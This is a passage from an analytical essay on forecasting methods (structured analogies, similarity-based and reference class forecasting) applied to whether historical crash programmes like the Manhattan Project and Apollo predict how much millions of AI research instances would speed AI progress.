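- Did scientists know the basic principles before the hiring began?
- How easily could people tell success from failure?
- How much did the pace of the work change?

The first four questions have much the same answers for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and the fifth can't be answered from their records. The German and Japanese bomb efforts failed, but neither had a surge, so they aren't evidence of how often a programme multiplies its workforce and still misses its goal. The most useful cases to add would therefore be surges that failed and surges in which staff grew much faster than equipment.

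Until someone adds such cases, it is only a hypothesis that extra researchers speed up a programme when the principles are known, equipment keeps pace and results are easy to check. AI research would not meet the equipment condition if computing power lagged far behind labour.

George and Bennett accept that extreme cases can make a causal mechanism easier to see, much as cancer researchers learn from high doses of a suspected carcinogen. But the findings may not transfer to other cases if the effect changes with scale or begins only above some threshold. The two famous programmes were extreme for their time, and an AI workforce of millions would be more extreme still.

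Cases can be collected quickly. McKinsey Quarterly describes how Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, compiled 53 counterinsurgency conflicts that resembled the war in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours. Getting comparable answers is harder when specialists share the work. Robert Dahl's 1966 book on political opposition in Western democracies had a distinguished author for each country but no tight common plan, so Dahl had to draw the findings together in a final chapter. Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell avoided this problem in their study of arms control treaties by holding every contributor to the same guidelines. A group of historians writing about crash programmes would also need shared guidelines.

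George did not think that general knowledge of this sort could replace an official's judgement about a new case. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong distrusted such judgement.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong thought that experts hold useful information about past cases but combine it unreliably. Their procedure, structured analogies, therefore has experts supply the cases and an administrator derive the forecast. It has five steps:

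1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases. Where possible, the description includes a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are to the target.
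4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the target.
5. The administrator derives a forecast from these entries by a fixed rule. In Green and Armstrong's test, the rule was to take the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated highest.

One expert in the test considered a hostile bid by one telecommunications company for another. The expert rated a bank takeover 8 out of 10 and matched it to the outcome "succeeded at about the offer price". The expert rated a merger of government agencies 4 and matched it to a higher price, and rated a merger of two facilities 3 and matched it to the sale of the mobile business alone. The rule excludes the last two analogies, so it predicts success at about the offer price.

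The test used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery and a threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam. Green and Armstrong disguised the ones that had already happened and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes, and the figures below are averages across the conflicts.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
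|---|---|
| Choosing an outcome at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one analogy | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The procedure did better than unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, an overall gap this large would appear only about 4% of the time. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where 73% of the unaided experts' forecasts were right, compared with 57% of the procedure's. The results also varied widely between conflicts, and only 8% of the procedure's forecasts were right on the telecommunications bid.

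Experts who could not think of any analogy counted as unaided. They were right 34% of the time, slightly more often than the others who worked unaided, so excluding them doesn't seem to have inflated the procedure's results by removing weaker experts. The last rows of the table are harder to interpret, because the 60% figure comes from just 23 forecasts and people who can recall two relevant cases from their own lives may be better forecasters for other reasons. Years of work as a conflict specialist don't explain their accuracy, though, since experts with five or more years were slightly less accurate than the rest.

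Green and Armstrong also let the experts make their own predictions after rating their analogies, and these were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases an expert's prediction contradicted the outcome of that expert's own analogies, and only 25% of those predictions were right. The rule, applied to the same experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time. Twenty-two cases are few, but they support giving the last step to the administrator. An expert who rates a discouraging precedent as the closest and then predicts success anyway is probably relying on the same unaided judgement that did poorly elsewhere in the test.

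Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), compared structured analogies with role-playing, in which students acted out the parts of the people in each conflict. The role-plays predicted 62% of decisions correctly, against 45% for structured analogies. Forecasters can evidently learn more from a small-scale imitation of a situation than from a past case. AI developers can do something similar by running more AI instances and measuring what happens.

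### Similarity-based forecasting

Some questions call for a number rather than a choice from a list of outcomes. A film studio, for example, can forecast a film's revenue by averaging the revenues of several earlier films, giving more weight to the most similar ones. If past case *i* had the outcome *x*ᵢ and a similarity rating *s*ᵢ, the forecast is Σ*s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ÷ Σ*s*ᵢ.

Suppose three earlier films made $40 million, $60 million and $120 million, and are rated 8, 5 and 2 for similarity to the new film. Multiplying each film's revenue by its rating gives 320, 300 and 240, which add up to 860. Dividing by the sum of the ratings, 15, gives a forecast of about $57 million. The plain average would be $73 million, because it gives the $120 million film the same weight as the others, and a forecast based only on the most similar film would be $40 million.

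In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) call their version of this idea similarity-based forecasting. It combines a broad set of past cases with a judgement about how closely each one resembles the target. In their test on film revenues, it produced better forecasts than regression models. A regression fits one formula to all the past films, linking revenue to features such as budget. Similarity ratings may do better because they can reflect features the formula leaves out, such as tone or audience.

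Their other study, of private-equity investments, found that a whole class of comparable investments was a better basis for decisions than a few that the investor already knew well. McKinsey Quarterly describes what is probably the same exercise. A group at a private-equity company first forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path step by step, and their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones by quality and average return. Their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The gap gave the group a specific claim to defend, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since some investments do earn twice the usual return.

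*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) extends the approach to company sales and tests it on several decades of American data. The method gave reasonable forecasts and needed little data. The crucial step was working out which characteristics of a company best predict its growth, and so which companies to treat as similar. Forecasters can work this out for companies from decades of sales figures, but there have been few research surges and there are hardly any measurements of them, so the ratings would rest on opinion.

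Averaging may also not help when experts supply the cases. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes similarity-weighted averages as the usual way to summarise experts' analogies. Yet when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies in their data, two of them weighted by similarity, accuracy was only 39% or 40%, compared with 46% when they used just the closest analogy. Perhaps the experts' second and third analogies were too loose to be useful evidence, even though being able to think of them was a good sign.

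### Later tests

Later researchers have used structured analogies to forecast quantities, with weaker results. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts about two government schemes in a European country. One subsidised laptops for students and the other trained parents in internet safety. The experts estimated five results, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop. The average error was 95% of the true value with unaided judgement and 87% with analogies, and the analogies made forecasts worse on two of the five questions.

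The experts also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The ranges from unaided experts contained it 38% of the time on average, compared with 36% for those who used analogies. Thinking about past cases therefore did not reduce their overconfidence.

Discussion seemed to help much more. Five experts who met over dinner, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast had an average error of 43%. Ten others had an average error of 69% using the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, but their experts had arranged it themselves, whereas a facilitator ran the dinner. All five diners also had high expertise, and one group is too small a sample to establish whether discussion helps.

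The test closest to a crash programme is by Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave business students a disguised description of a European mission to another planet and asked what share of its scientific objectives it would achieve, with five ranges to choose from. Unaided students were right 23% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. After listing analogies, 27% were right, and 57% of the discussion groups were right.

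These gains are less impressive than they look. The same students used the three methods in turn over about a week, so they had already considered the question twice by the time they met in groups. They also had laptops and internet access. The percentages imply about 12 correct answers both the first time, when 53 students answered, and the second, when 45 did. The apparent gain from analogies could therefore be due entirely to which students were absent.

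In both studies the participants made the final forecasts themselves, so neither tested the rule that Green and Armstrong relied on. Litsiou and colleagues cite a more favourable 2018 review by Armstrong and Green, in which structured analogies reduced errors by an average of 40% over ten comparisons. But those comparisons came from only three studies, and the reviewers had invented the method. It is reasonable to expect structured analogies to beat unstructured opinion by some margin, but even in the original test more than half of the forecasts were wrong.

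### A panel on the test claim

Most arguments about crash programmes and AI are unaided judgements with one or two famous cases attached, so the procedure could still improve them. Experts would have to think of several cases before reaching a conclusion, and a fixed rule would stop them from ignoring the awkward ones. But the accuracy figures don't carry over, because none of the tests of structured analogies involved forecasting a quantity far beyond anything that had happened before. The conflict experts chose from short lists of familiar outcomes, such as a strike or a settlement. Participants in the later studies did forecast quantities, but these were shares of a population or numbers of weeks, well within ordinary experience.

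The 60% figure is especially hard to claim because it depended on experts who had lived through their closest analogy, and hardly anyone alive worked on the Manhattan Project. Forecasts based on second-hand accounts were right 37% of the time, and forecasts based on the experience of the expert or someone close to them were right 49% of the time. Nobody has direct experience of a workforce of millions of AI instances either, so panellists would also be guessing about the target case when they rated its similarity to other cases.

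A panel would first need a precise question. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run an AI workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million human researchers, so panellists who pictured different points in that range would be forecasting different events. The administrator could specify the low end and ask: "A developer's research labour rises from 5,000 people to the equivalent of 2 million within two years, while its computing power for experiments triples. How much faster does its research on AI capabilities become?" The answers could be less than 2 times, 2 to 20 times, 20 to 200 times, and more than 200 times. Labour grows 400-fold, so a proportionate increase in the speed of research would fall in the top band, while Aschenbrenner's tenfold estimate would fall in the second.

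Ruling out a negligible effect would not narrow this down much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that it would be a strong assumption to expect hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers to make almost no difference. That is plausible, but it is consistent with every band above the first and with most of the first.

One panellist's entry for Apollo might look like this:

| Part of the form | Entry |
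|---|---|
| Analogy | NASA's expansion, 1960–65 |
| Source of knowledge | Official statistics and published histories |
| Similarities | The workforce multiplied within a few years; spending reached national scale; managers directed the work at a set goal |
| Differences | The workforce grew ninefold, not 400-fold; budget and facilities grew with it; NASA recruited people and could not copy them; success was easy to recognise |
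| Similarity rating | 3 out of 10 |
| Matching outcome | None. The programme met its goal, but its records do not show how much faster the work went |

The rating is a matter of opinion, and another panellist might defend a 5. The last entry matters more. Apollo would count as a "yes" if the administrator had asked whether the programme would meet its goal, but it has no outcome to match a question about speed, so panellists cannot use it under the rule. The Manhattan Project has the same problem. To answer the question about speed, panellists would have to find less famous cases in which someone measured the pace of research before and after the workforce grew.

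Safety research needs a separate form. For work that benchmarks can measure, the outcomes on the form could be ranges for how quickly developers reduce a known failure, such as deception. For conceptual alignment research, the administrator would struggle to write a list of outcomes that both believers and sceptics accept, and without one the experts could not match their analogies to outcomes.

Even with good cases, a similarity-weighted average cannot fall outside the range of those cases. If a panel found three surges in which research became 2, 3 and 6 times faster, its forecast would have to lie between 2 and 6, whatever the ratings and however large the AI workforce. Picking the closest case has the same limit. The panel could not forecast a 400-fold speed-up unless something like it had already happened, so a low forecast would partly reflect the lack of precedents and would be weak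 evidence against the test claim. The panel could instead average how much faster research became for each doubling of labour, but it would then be assuming that the relationship continues far beyond the past cases.

A panel's forecast would have better support if the administrator asked about a tenfold increase in research labour, which is close to the increase at NASA. Developers may soon pass a tenfold increase, and the panel could then compare its forecast with the result before anyone relied on the panel's judgement about a larger one.

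## Choosing a reference class

A forecaster with enough past cases can count how they turned out instead of weighing each one. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class, and its base rate is the share that succeeded, or the typical cost or delay. The test claim already uses a reference class, because it is about how crash programmes turned out as a group. But AI research also belongs to other classes, some with much less encouraging records.

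### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the idea with a project of his own. In the 1970s he belonged to a team of academics and teachers who were writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts that when the members each wrote down how long the work would take, their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He said that about 40% of them had given up, and that all those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

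The expert had made two very different forecasts from the same knowledge. The first was an inside view, based on the details of the case itself, and the second was an outside view, based on the record of similar cases. Inside views tend to be optimistic because a plan lists the necessary steps but leaves out most of what could interrupt them. The record of past projects includes the interruptions, even those nobody could have foreseen.

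Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Flyvbjerg's data on railways. A planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 40% to the original estimate, while one who will accept only a 10% risk of an overrun should add 68%.

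Few projects are exactly average, so forecasters also need a way to use what they know about the new case. *The outside view* quotes advice from Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo, who suggest making an intuitive prediction and then moving it towards the class average. In their example, an executive expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films earn $40 million on average, and the estimated correlation between such predictions and actual results is 0.6. The prediction should keep 60% of its distance from the average, which gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. Kahneman and Lovallo calculate 95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95), or $62 million, but their formula is the wrong way round, since it would move a perfectly reliable prediction, with a correlation of 1, all the way to the average.

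A prediction of a kind that has no record of accuracy should stay very close to the average for its reference class. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens when research labour grows several hundredfold, so by this rule a forecast for AI would depend almost entirely on the class average, and therefore on the choice of class.

### Does it improve forecasts?

Flyvbjerg found that actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and that cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. He blames optimism, and also deliberate understatement by people who want their own project approved. If the cause were poor data or crude models, he argues, the errors would average near zero and shrink as methods improved.

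The best evidence that his remedy works comes from Britain, which made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that the average overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. She also compared the later British projects with American ones whose planners had not used the method. British planners set budgets meant to give each project a 50% chance of staying within them, and 62% did. American planners aimed for 70% and achieved 53%.

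The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect. The earlier figure comes from a government review of 50 large public projects, whereas 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, the type with the smallest errors in Flyvbjerg's data. Park also had to leave out projects the government cancelled, which may have included some of the worst. The later results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method seems to have brought budgets to about the right level on average, but planners could not use it to predict which projects would go wrong.

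Most of the 61 articles that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favoured reference class forecasting. However, a study of Icelandic roads found little reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already accurate, and in a long-running study of one Danish public project it did not improve the estimates. The review also cites a 2017 survey that found no statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness outside engineering projects. Its success with roads is therefore weak evidence that it would work for research, where even the goal may change along the way.

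Flyvbjerg uses Apollo itself as an example in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022). He writes that NASA's engineers first estimated its cost at $10 billion, then raised this to $13 billion after the agency's leaders told them they had assumed everything would work. The leaders raised it again to $20 billion before they went to Congress. Flyvbjerg considers this the main reason Apollo kept to its budget. The leaders based the extra $7 billion on judgement rather than a reference class, so the episode mainly shows the value of allowing for surprises.

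NASA's leaders also objected when people called Apollo unique, insisting that the basic knowledge, technology and resources already existed. Flyvbjerg thinks project managers in general exaggerate how unusual their work is. He cites research on computing projects in which managers who saw their project as unique did significantly worse than the rest. He accepts, however, that an outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to a workforce of millions of AI instances.

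### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and these can have very different base rates. In *Multitudinous outside views*, the forecaster David Manheim asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, then 37, might live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim is also a dictator, and more specifically one who leads a small nuclear power and knows that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme and was later killed. That last description may capture what matters most, but it fits nobody else, so it provides no base rate.

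The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability in terms of frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. To forecast a 50-year-old smoker's lifespan, one would use figures for 50-year-old smokers instead of figures for all adults. This is sensible, but it doesn't always pick out one class. Suppose the smoker also runs marathons. There may be good statistics on smokers and on marathon runners but none on people who are both, and neither of those classes is narrower than the other. "Reliable" is also a matter of degree, so two people can follow the rule and choose different classes.

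Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise whether probability is defined as a frequency, a degree of belief, a logical relation between statements or a physical tendency. Some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but only by placing so few constraints on probabilities that they no longer explain why anyone should be guided by them. Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. A project can then have one probability of success given that it is a crash programme and another given that it is an AI project, without contradiction. He concedes that people must still work out which of the two to act on.

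Statistical tools don't remove that difficulty for a single forecast like the test claim. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that they can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

Choosing a class also involves a trade-off between size and relevance. If half the projects in a class of four succeeded, the standard error of that success rate is 25 percentage points. With 400 projects it is only 2.5 points, but a class that large will probably include many projects with little in common with the new one. Sometimes the narrow class is empty. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so one team that Cantarelli and colleagues cite recommends estimating the cost from other kinds of project with similar novelty and complexity.

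Kahneman and Lovallo make a similar suggestion about a chemical company that plans to make olefins with a new process. Chemical plants that introduced new processes may be a better reference class than existing olefin plants, because the newness of the technology may affect the outcome more than the product does. This agrees with Bartha's first condition for analogies, that the shared features must be connected to the outcome. For the test claim, this reasoning favours a class defined by how labour grew in relation to equipment over one defined by fame or national importance.

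The Department for Transport's *TAG A1.2 Cost Estimation*, the British guidance for transport planners, notes that different parts of a project often require different reference classes. The test claim could also be divided, with separate classes for how fast a developer can add labour, how much faster capability research then becomes, and whether safety research reaches its goals.

### The dispute among AI forecasters

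Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Outside View's Domain* that the outside view applies only to some kinds of question. In his imaginary dialogue, Plato argues that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake up. Whenever his opponent points out a difference between death and sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view.

Phaecrinon answers that the research on outside views concerned tasks people had done many times with much the same difficulties, such as writing textbooks or finishing their Christmas shopping. Engineers do well with the inside view when they understand every part of a machine, which is how they could choose a design that would land on the Moon before anyone had done it. He doesn't expect either view to do well when a process is both new and poorly understood. But people who argue about its causes can at least test each other's claims, whereas two people who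 each find a different reference class self-evident have no way to settle their disagreement.

Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. We trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have worked before, which is itself an outside view. An estimate from a loose reference class may be poor and still be the best one available. One reader proposed treating the questions separately, since past experience seems more relevant to how much progress a small team will make than to how powerful AI can become. The test claim is about the progress of a research workforce, which favours using past cases, but the size and nature of that workforce are unlike anything in the record.

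Manheim addresses the problem by consulting several classes, though he accepts that each depends on a model of how the world works. To predict AI's impact over the next decade, he suggests, the economist Robin Hanson might look at supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky might look at the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match recent progress in computing. Readers wanted to know how to weight the classes, and one offered $100 for a solution. Manheim replied that a causal model would help more than weights, because it shows which record to consult. For example, if share prices move randomly, the forecaster needs to know how much similar shares fluctuate, and their past price levels hardly matter. Kahneman also favoured using more than one class. In a 2023 interview, he said that if the classes led to different forecasts, the forecaster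 needed to think more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, recommended dropping the term "outside view". He had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by guesswork, and dismissing ideas because they sounded like science fiction. He thought people were crediting these methods with the results of experiments on reference classes, and he wanted them to name the method they were using. One reader replied that people usually make their method clear anyway. The same reader thought most intellectuals use outside views too little, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough.

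Yudkowsky worried instead that, under Kokotajlo's proposal, people would simply relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. By his test, an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Another reader objected that this is a matter of degree, since even assuming that next year will resemble the last ten is a judgement.

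The argument from crash programmes is an analogy by Yudkowsky's test, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo are more like each other than either is like a developer that copies a trained model and may add little hardware. This doesn't refute the argument, but it means the accuracy of reference class forecasts for British roads doesn't support it.

### Four classes for the test claim

The test claim uses crash programmes as its reference class. If we count only the best-known examples, we can predict that a large, well-supplied effort will probably reach its goal, but not how much faster the work will go.

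A second class is the long-run growth of national research workforces, which has much better statistics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares research effort with its results in various industries, products and firms. Chip density has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, fallen. Each unit of effort therefore yields about one forty-first of the growth it did in the 1930s.

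If this record is a guide, much more labour will bring no lasting increase in the pace of progress. But the workforce grew over decades, while the remaining problems became harder. A workforce that multiplied within two years would at first face problems of roughly today's difficulty.

A rough calculation for chips shows how much this matters. An 18-fold increase spread over 20 doublings means that each doubling took about 16% more research than the one before. Suppose the industry had multiplied its workforce by 18 at the start and its pace had initially risen in proportion. The first doubling would have taken about six weeks instead of two years, but the twentieth would have taken 21 months, and all twenty together about 12 years instead of 40. The industry would have gone about three times as fast overall with 18 times the labour. Even this threefold speedup assumes that an immediate increase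 in labour brings a proportionate increase in pace, which is what the test claim needs to establish.

Some economists dispute that research has become less productive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms now obtain more patents per unit of research input on average, and that patenting responds to extra research at least as strongly as it used to. But firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, the national record is compatible with large increases in research labour having produced large increases in invention. However, a patent may represent a trivial idea or an important one, and difficulty selling ideas would not explain the chip figures, which measure a technical result.

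The growth of the AI field is a third class, and the narrowest of the four. Since about 2012, the field's workforce, funding and computing power have all grown quickly, and AI systems have improved quickly too. This record is a reason to expect more fast progress if all three keep growing. It does not directly show what would happen if labour grew far more than computing power, although researchers have tried to estimate this from the same data.

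The starting date also affects whether the history of AI supports optimism or pessimism. A history that begins in 2012 consists almost entirely of success, but one that begins in the 1950s includes two periods, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, when disappointed funders withdrew after years of expansion.

The fourth class is general-purpose technologies, which can be used in most parts of the economy but often spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share reached about half by 1920. At first, many owners used a large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

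Electricity is a good precedent for the spread of AI through the economy, but a weaker one for the test claim, which concerns research inside companies that build AI and can reorganise around it quickly. It still gives a reason to expect a delay, because a laboratory designed for a few thousand people may have to change how it assigns and checks work before it can use millions of AI instances well.

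| Reference class | What its record predicts | Main weakness for the test claim |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programmes | A well-supplied effort will probably reach its goal | Few cases, chosen for their fame, with no measure of pace |
| National research workforces | Much more labour will bring little or no lasting increase in pace | Labour grew slowly while problems became harder |
| The AI field | Fast progress while labour, money and computing power all grow | Cannot easily separate labour from computing power |
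| General-purpose technologies | Large benefits after years or decades of reorganisation | Measures use across the economy, not the pace of research |

None of these records predicts that progress will rise in proportion to labour. A forecaster couldn't sensibly average them either, because they predict different things: a chance of success, a pace and a delay.

Reichenbach's rule would probably select national research workforces, since the narrower classes lack reliable statistics on labour and pace. These workforces are a reasonable starting point for capability research, especially the chip record, which follows one measurable target over decades. They also suit benchmark work on safety, which has measurable targets too. For conceptual alignment research, medicine may offer better precedents, because people can disagree for years about whether a medical research programme has succeeded.

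### Counting only famous successes

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance of success from a few cases. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first case, and that the cases are independent and have the same chance of success. Crash programmes hardly meet these conditions, but the rule is useful for showing how much the choice of cases matters.

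Suppose someone counts the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the wartime Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which grew from a few dozen people to about 4,000 and developed much of the Allies' microwave radar. All three succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the observed cases, then gives a 4/5, or 80%, chance that the next surge will succeed. If a critic adds three disappointments, making three successes in six cases, the estimate falls to 4/8, or 50%, the same as the rule gives with no cases at all.

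The critic might start with the American war on cancer. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in the next six years. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, but the US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because cancers are detected earlier and treated better. Some of the newer treatments grew out of basic research that the programme had funded. The programme would have counted as a failure in 1980, but it might now count as a slow and partial success.

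Japan's Fifth Generation project is closer in subject. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, using many processors at once and programs written in formal logic. The researchers produced working machines, but industry made little use of them, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. Its defenders point to the prototypes and the researchers it trained. The project may also be too small to count as a research surge, since its central laboratory employed only about a hundred researchers.

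The third candidate is the doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Its supporters' stated goal was the doubling itself, which Congress met, and there was no agreed scientific target. By the time the rapid growth stopped, universities had expanded and more scientists were competing for grants. The share of applications that won funding dropped from about 30% to about 20%. Critics see the doubling as an example of how not to expand research. Defenders reply that medical research can take decades to produce benefits, and that nobody knows what scientists would have discovered without the money.

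Disputes over whether to include these three cases, and how to label them, can move the estimate anywhere between 50% and 88%, even when everyone agrees on what happened. If the war on cancer counts as a success, there are four successes in six cases and Laplace's rule gives 5/8, or about 63%. If the other two also count as successes, it gives 7/8, or about 88%. If the war on cancer counts as a failure and the other two don't belong in the class, it gives 4/6, or about 67%.

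Reference classes often omit failures. Kahneman's team would have learned from a list of completed curricula that the work takes seven to ten years, but not that 40% of teams give up. Cantarelli and colleagues repeat Lovallo and his co-authors' precaution of assembling a large pool of projects first and then selecting from it by stated criteria. For research surges, the criterion could be that a programme's staff at least tripled within five years, whatever the result. Such a list would probably include many largely forgotten programmes, whose records may be hard to find. The compilers would also need to decide in advance what counts as the outcome, and to look for changes in pace as well as goals met.

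## Counting human workers and AI instances in the same unit

A rule such as "staff at least tripled within five years" is easy to apply to past programmes because their staff were people. Forecasts of automated AI research may be given in copies of a model or in the number of human researchers whose work those copies could match. The hundreds of thousands of people credited with building the bomb or reaching the Moon include electricians and cafeteria workers, and it is often unclear whether the predicted millions of AI researchers are copies or human equivalents. Depending on the figures chosen, the AI workforce can come out smaller than NASA's or thousands of times larger than the Manhattan Project's research staff.

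### Who worked on the bomb and for NASA

Wellerstein's figures come from the personnel volume (1946) of the official history written by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb project. It describes a workforce that ranged from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. The number of construction workers peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944 and fell to 46,726 by the end of that year, as they finished the plants. Some then took jobs running the plants. Plant operators and laboratory staff together reached 68,928 in May 1945.

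The project's overall employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, when as many as seven in ten employees were builders. Adding the two separate peaks gives about 159,000, but they came 13 months apart.

The history does not separate researchers from plant operators, so any figure for research alone is an estimate. The main laboratories were at Los Alamos, Chicago, Berkeley, New York and Oak Ridge, with a smaller one in Dayton, Ohio. Los Alamos had about 2,000 people. If none of the others was larger, the six had at most about 12,000 in total, including technicians and office staff. An estimate of 10,000 for research is probably too high, and even that is only 8% of the peak workforce.

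A headcount is a crude measure of labour, partly because it ignores hours worked. In August 1943 DuPont, the contractor at Hanford, cut the builders' working week from 58 hours to 48, so each supplied 17% less labour. Electricians and steamfitters began leaving much faster, and in September General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a 54-hour week. A headcount also treats very different jobs as equal. When the project needed 2,500 more electricians, officials borrowed them from other employers for ninety days. Many scientists demanded salaries that the Manhattan District thought unjustified, and it paid because the project could not succeed without them.

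Wellerstein's total of about half a million people for the Manhattan Project is nearly four times the project's peak workforce. The total counts hires, so someone who quit and came back may appear twice. Comparing one programme's total with another's peak can mislead, even when both programmes built bombs. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people in all, which is almost five times the American peak but about a quarter more than the American total.

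The total number of AI instances a developer had ever run would mean very little, because a developer can start a thousand in the morning and stop them by noon. The AI estimates below describe labour available at one time, so the comparable figure for a past surge is its peak workforce.

NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 includes eleven contractor employees for each of the agency's own. It covers every occupation, including machinists and clerks as well as engineers. If we assume that one worker in five was a scientist or engineer, NASA's research and engineering staff would have been about 80,000, and Apollo's perhaps half that, in line with its share of the budget. A share of one in ten would give 41,000 for NASA as a whole, and one in three would give 137,000.

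This comparison should include engineers, because much of AI research is also engineering. It should exclude builders and plant operators, because estimates of the AI workforce leave out their counterparts, the people who make chips, build data centres and keep the power on.

### From tokens to researchers

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model produces tokens when it reasons about a problem or writes code, so the number a developer can generate in a day is a rough measure of how much work its hardware can do. Chan and colleagues turn this into a number of human-equivalent researchers with one division:

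human-equivalent researchers = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

They estimate that OpenAI has the hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's eight-hour day corresponds to 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They then vary the tokens per researcher-day tenfold in each direction, from 50,000 to 5 million, which gives a range from 200 million researchers down to 2 million. This range doesn't account for error in the estimate of how many tokens OpenAI can generate each day.

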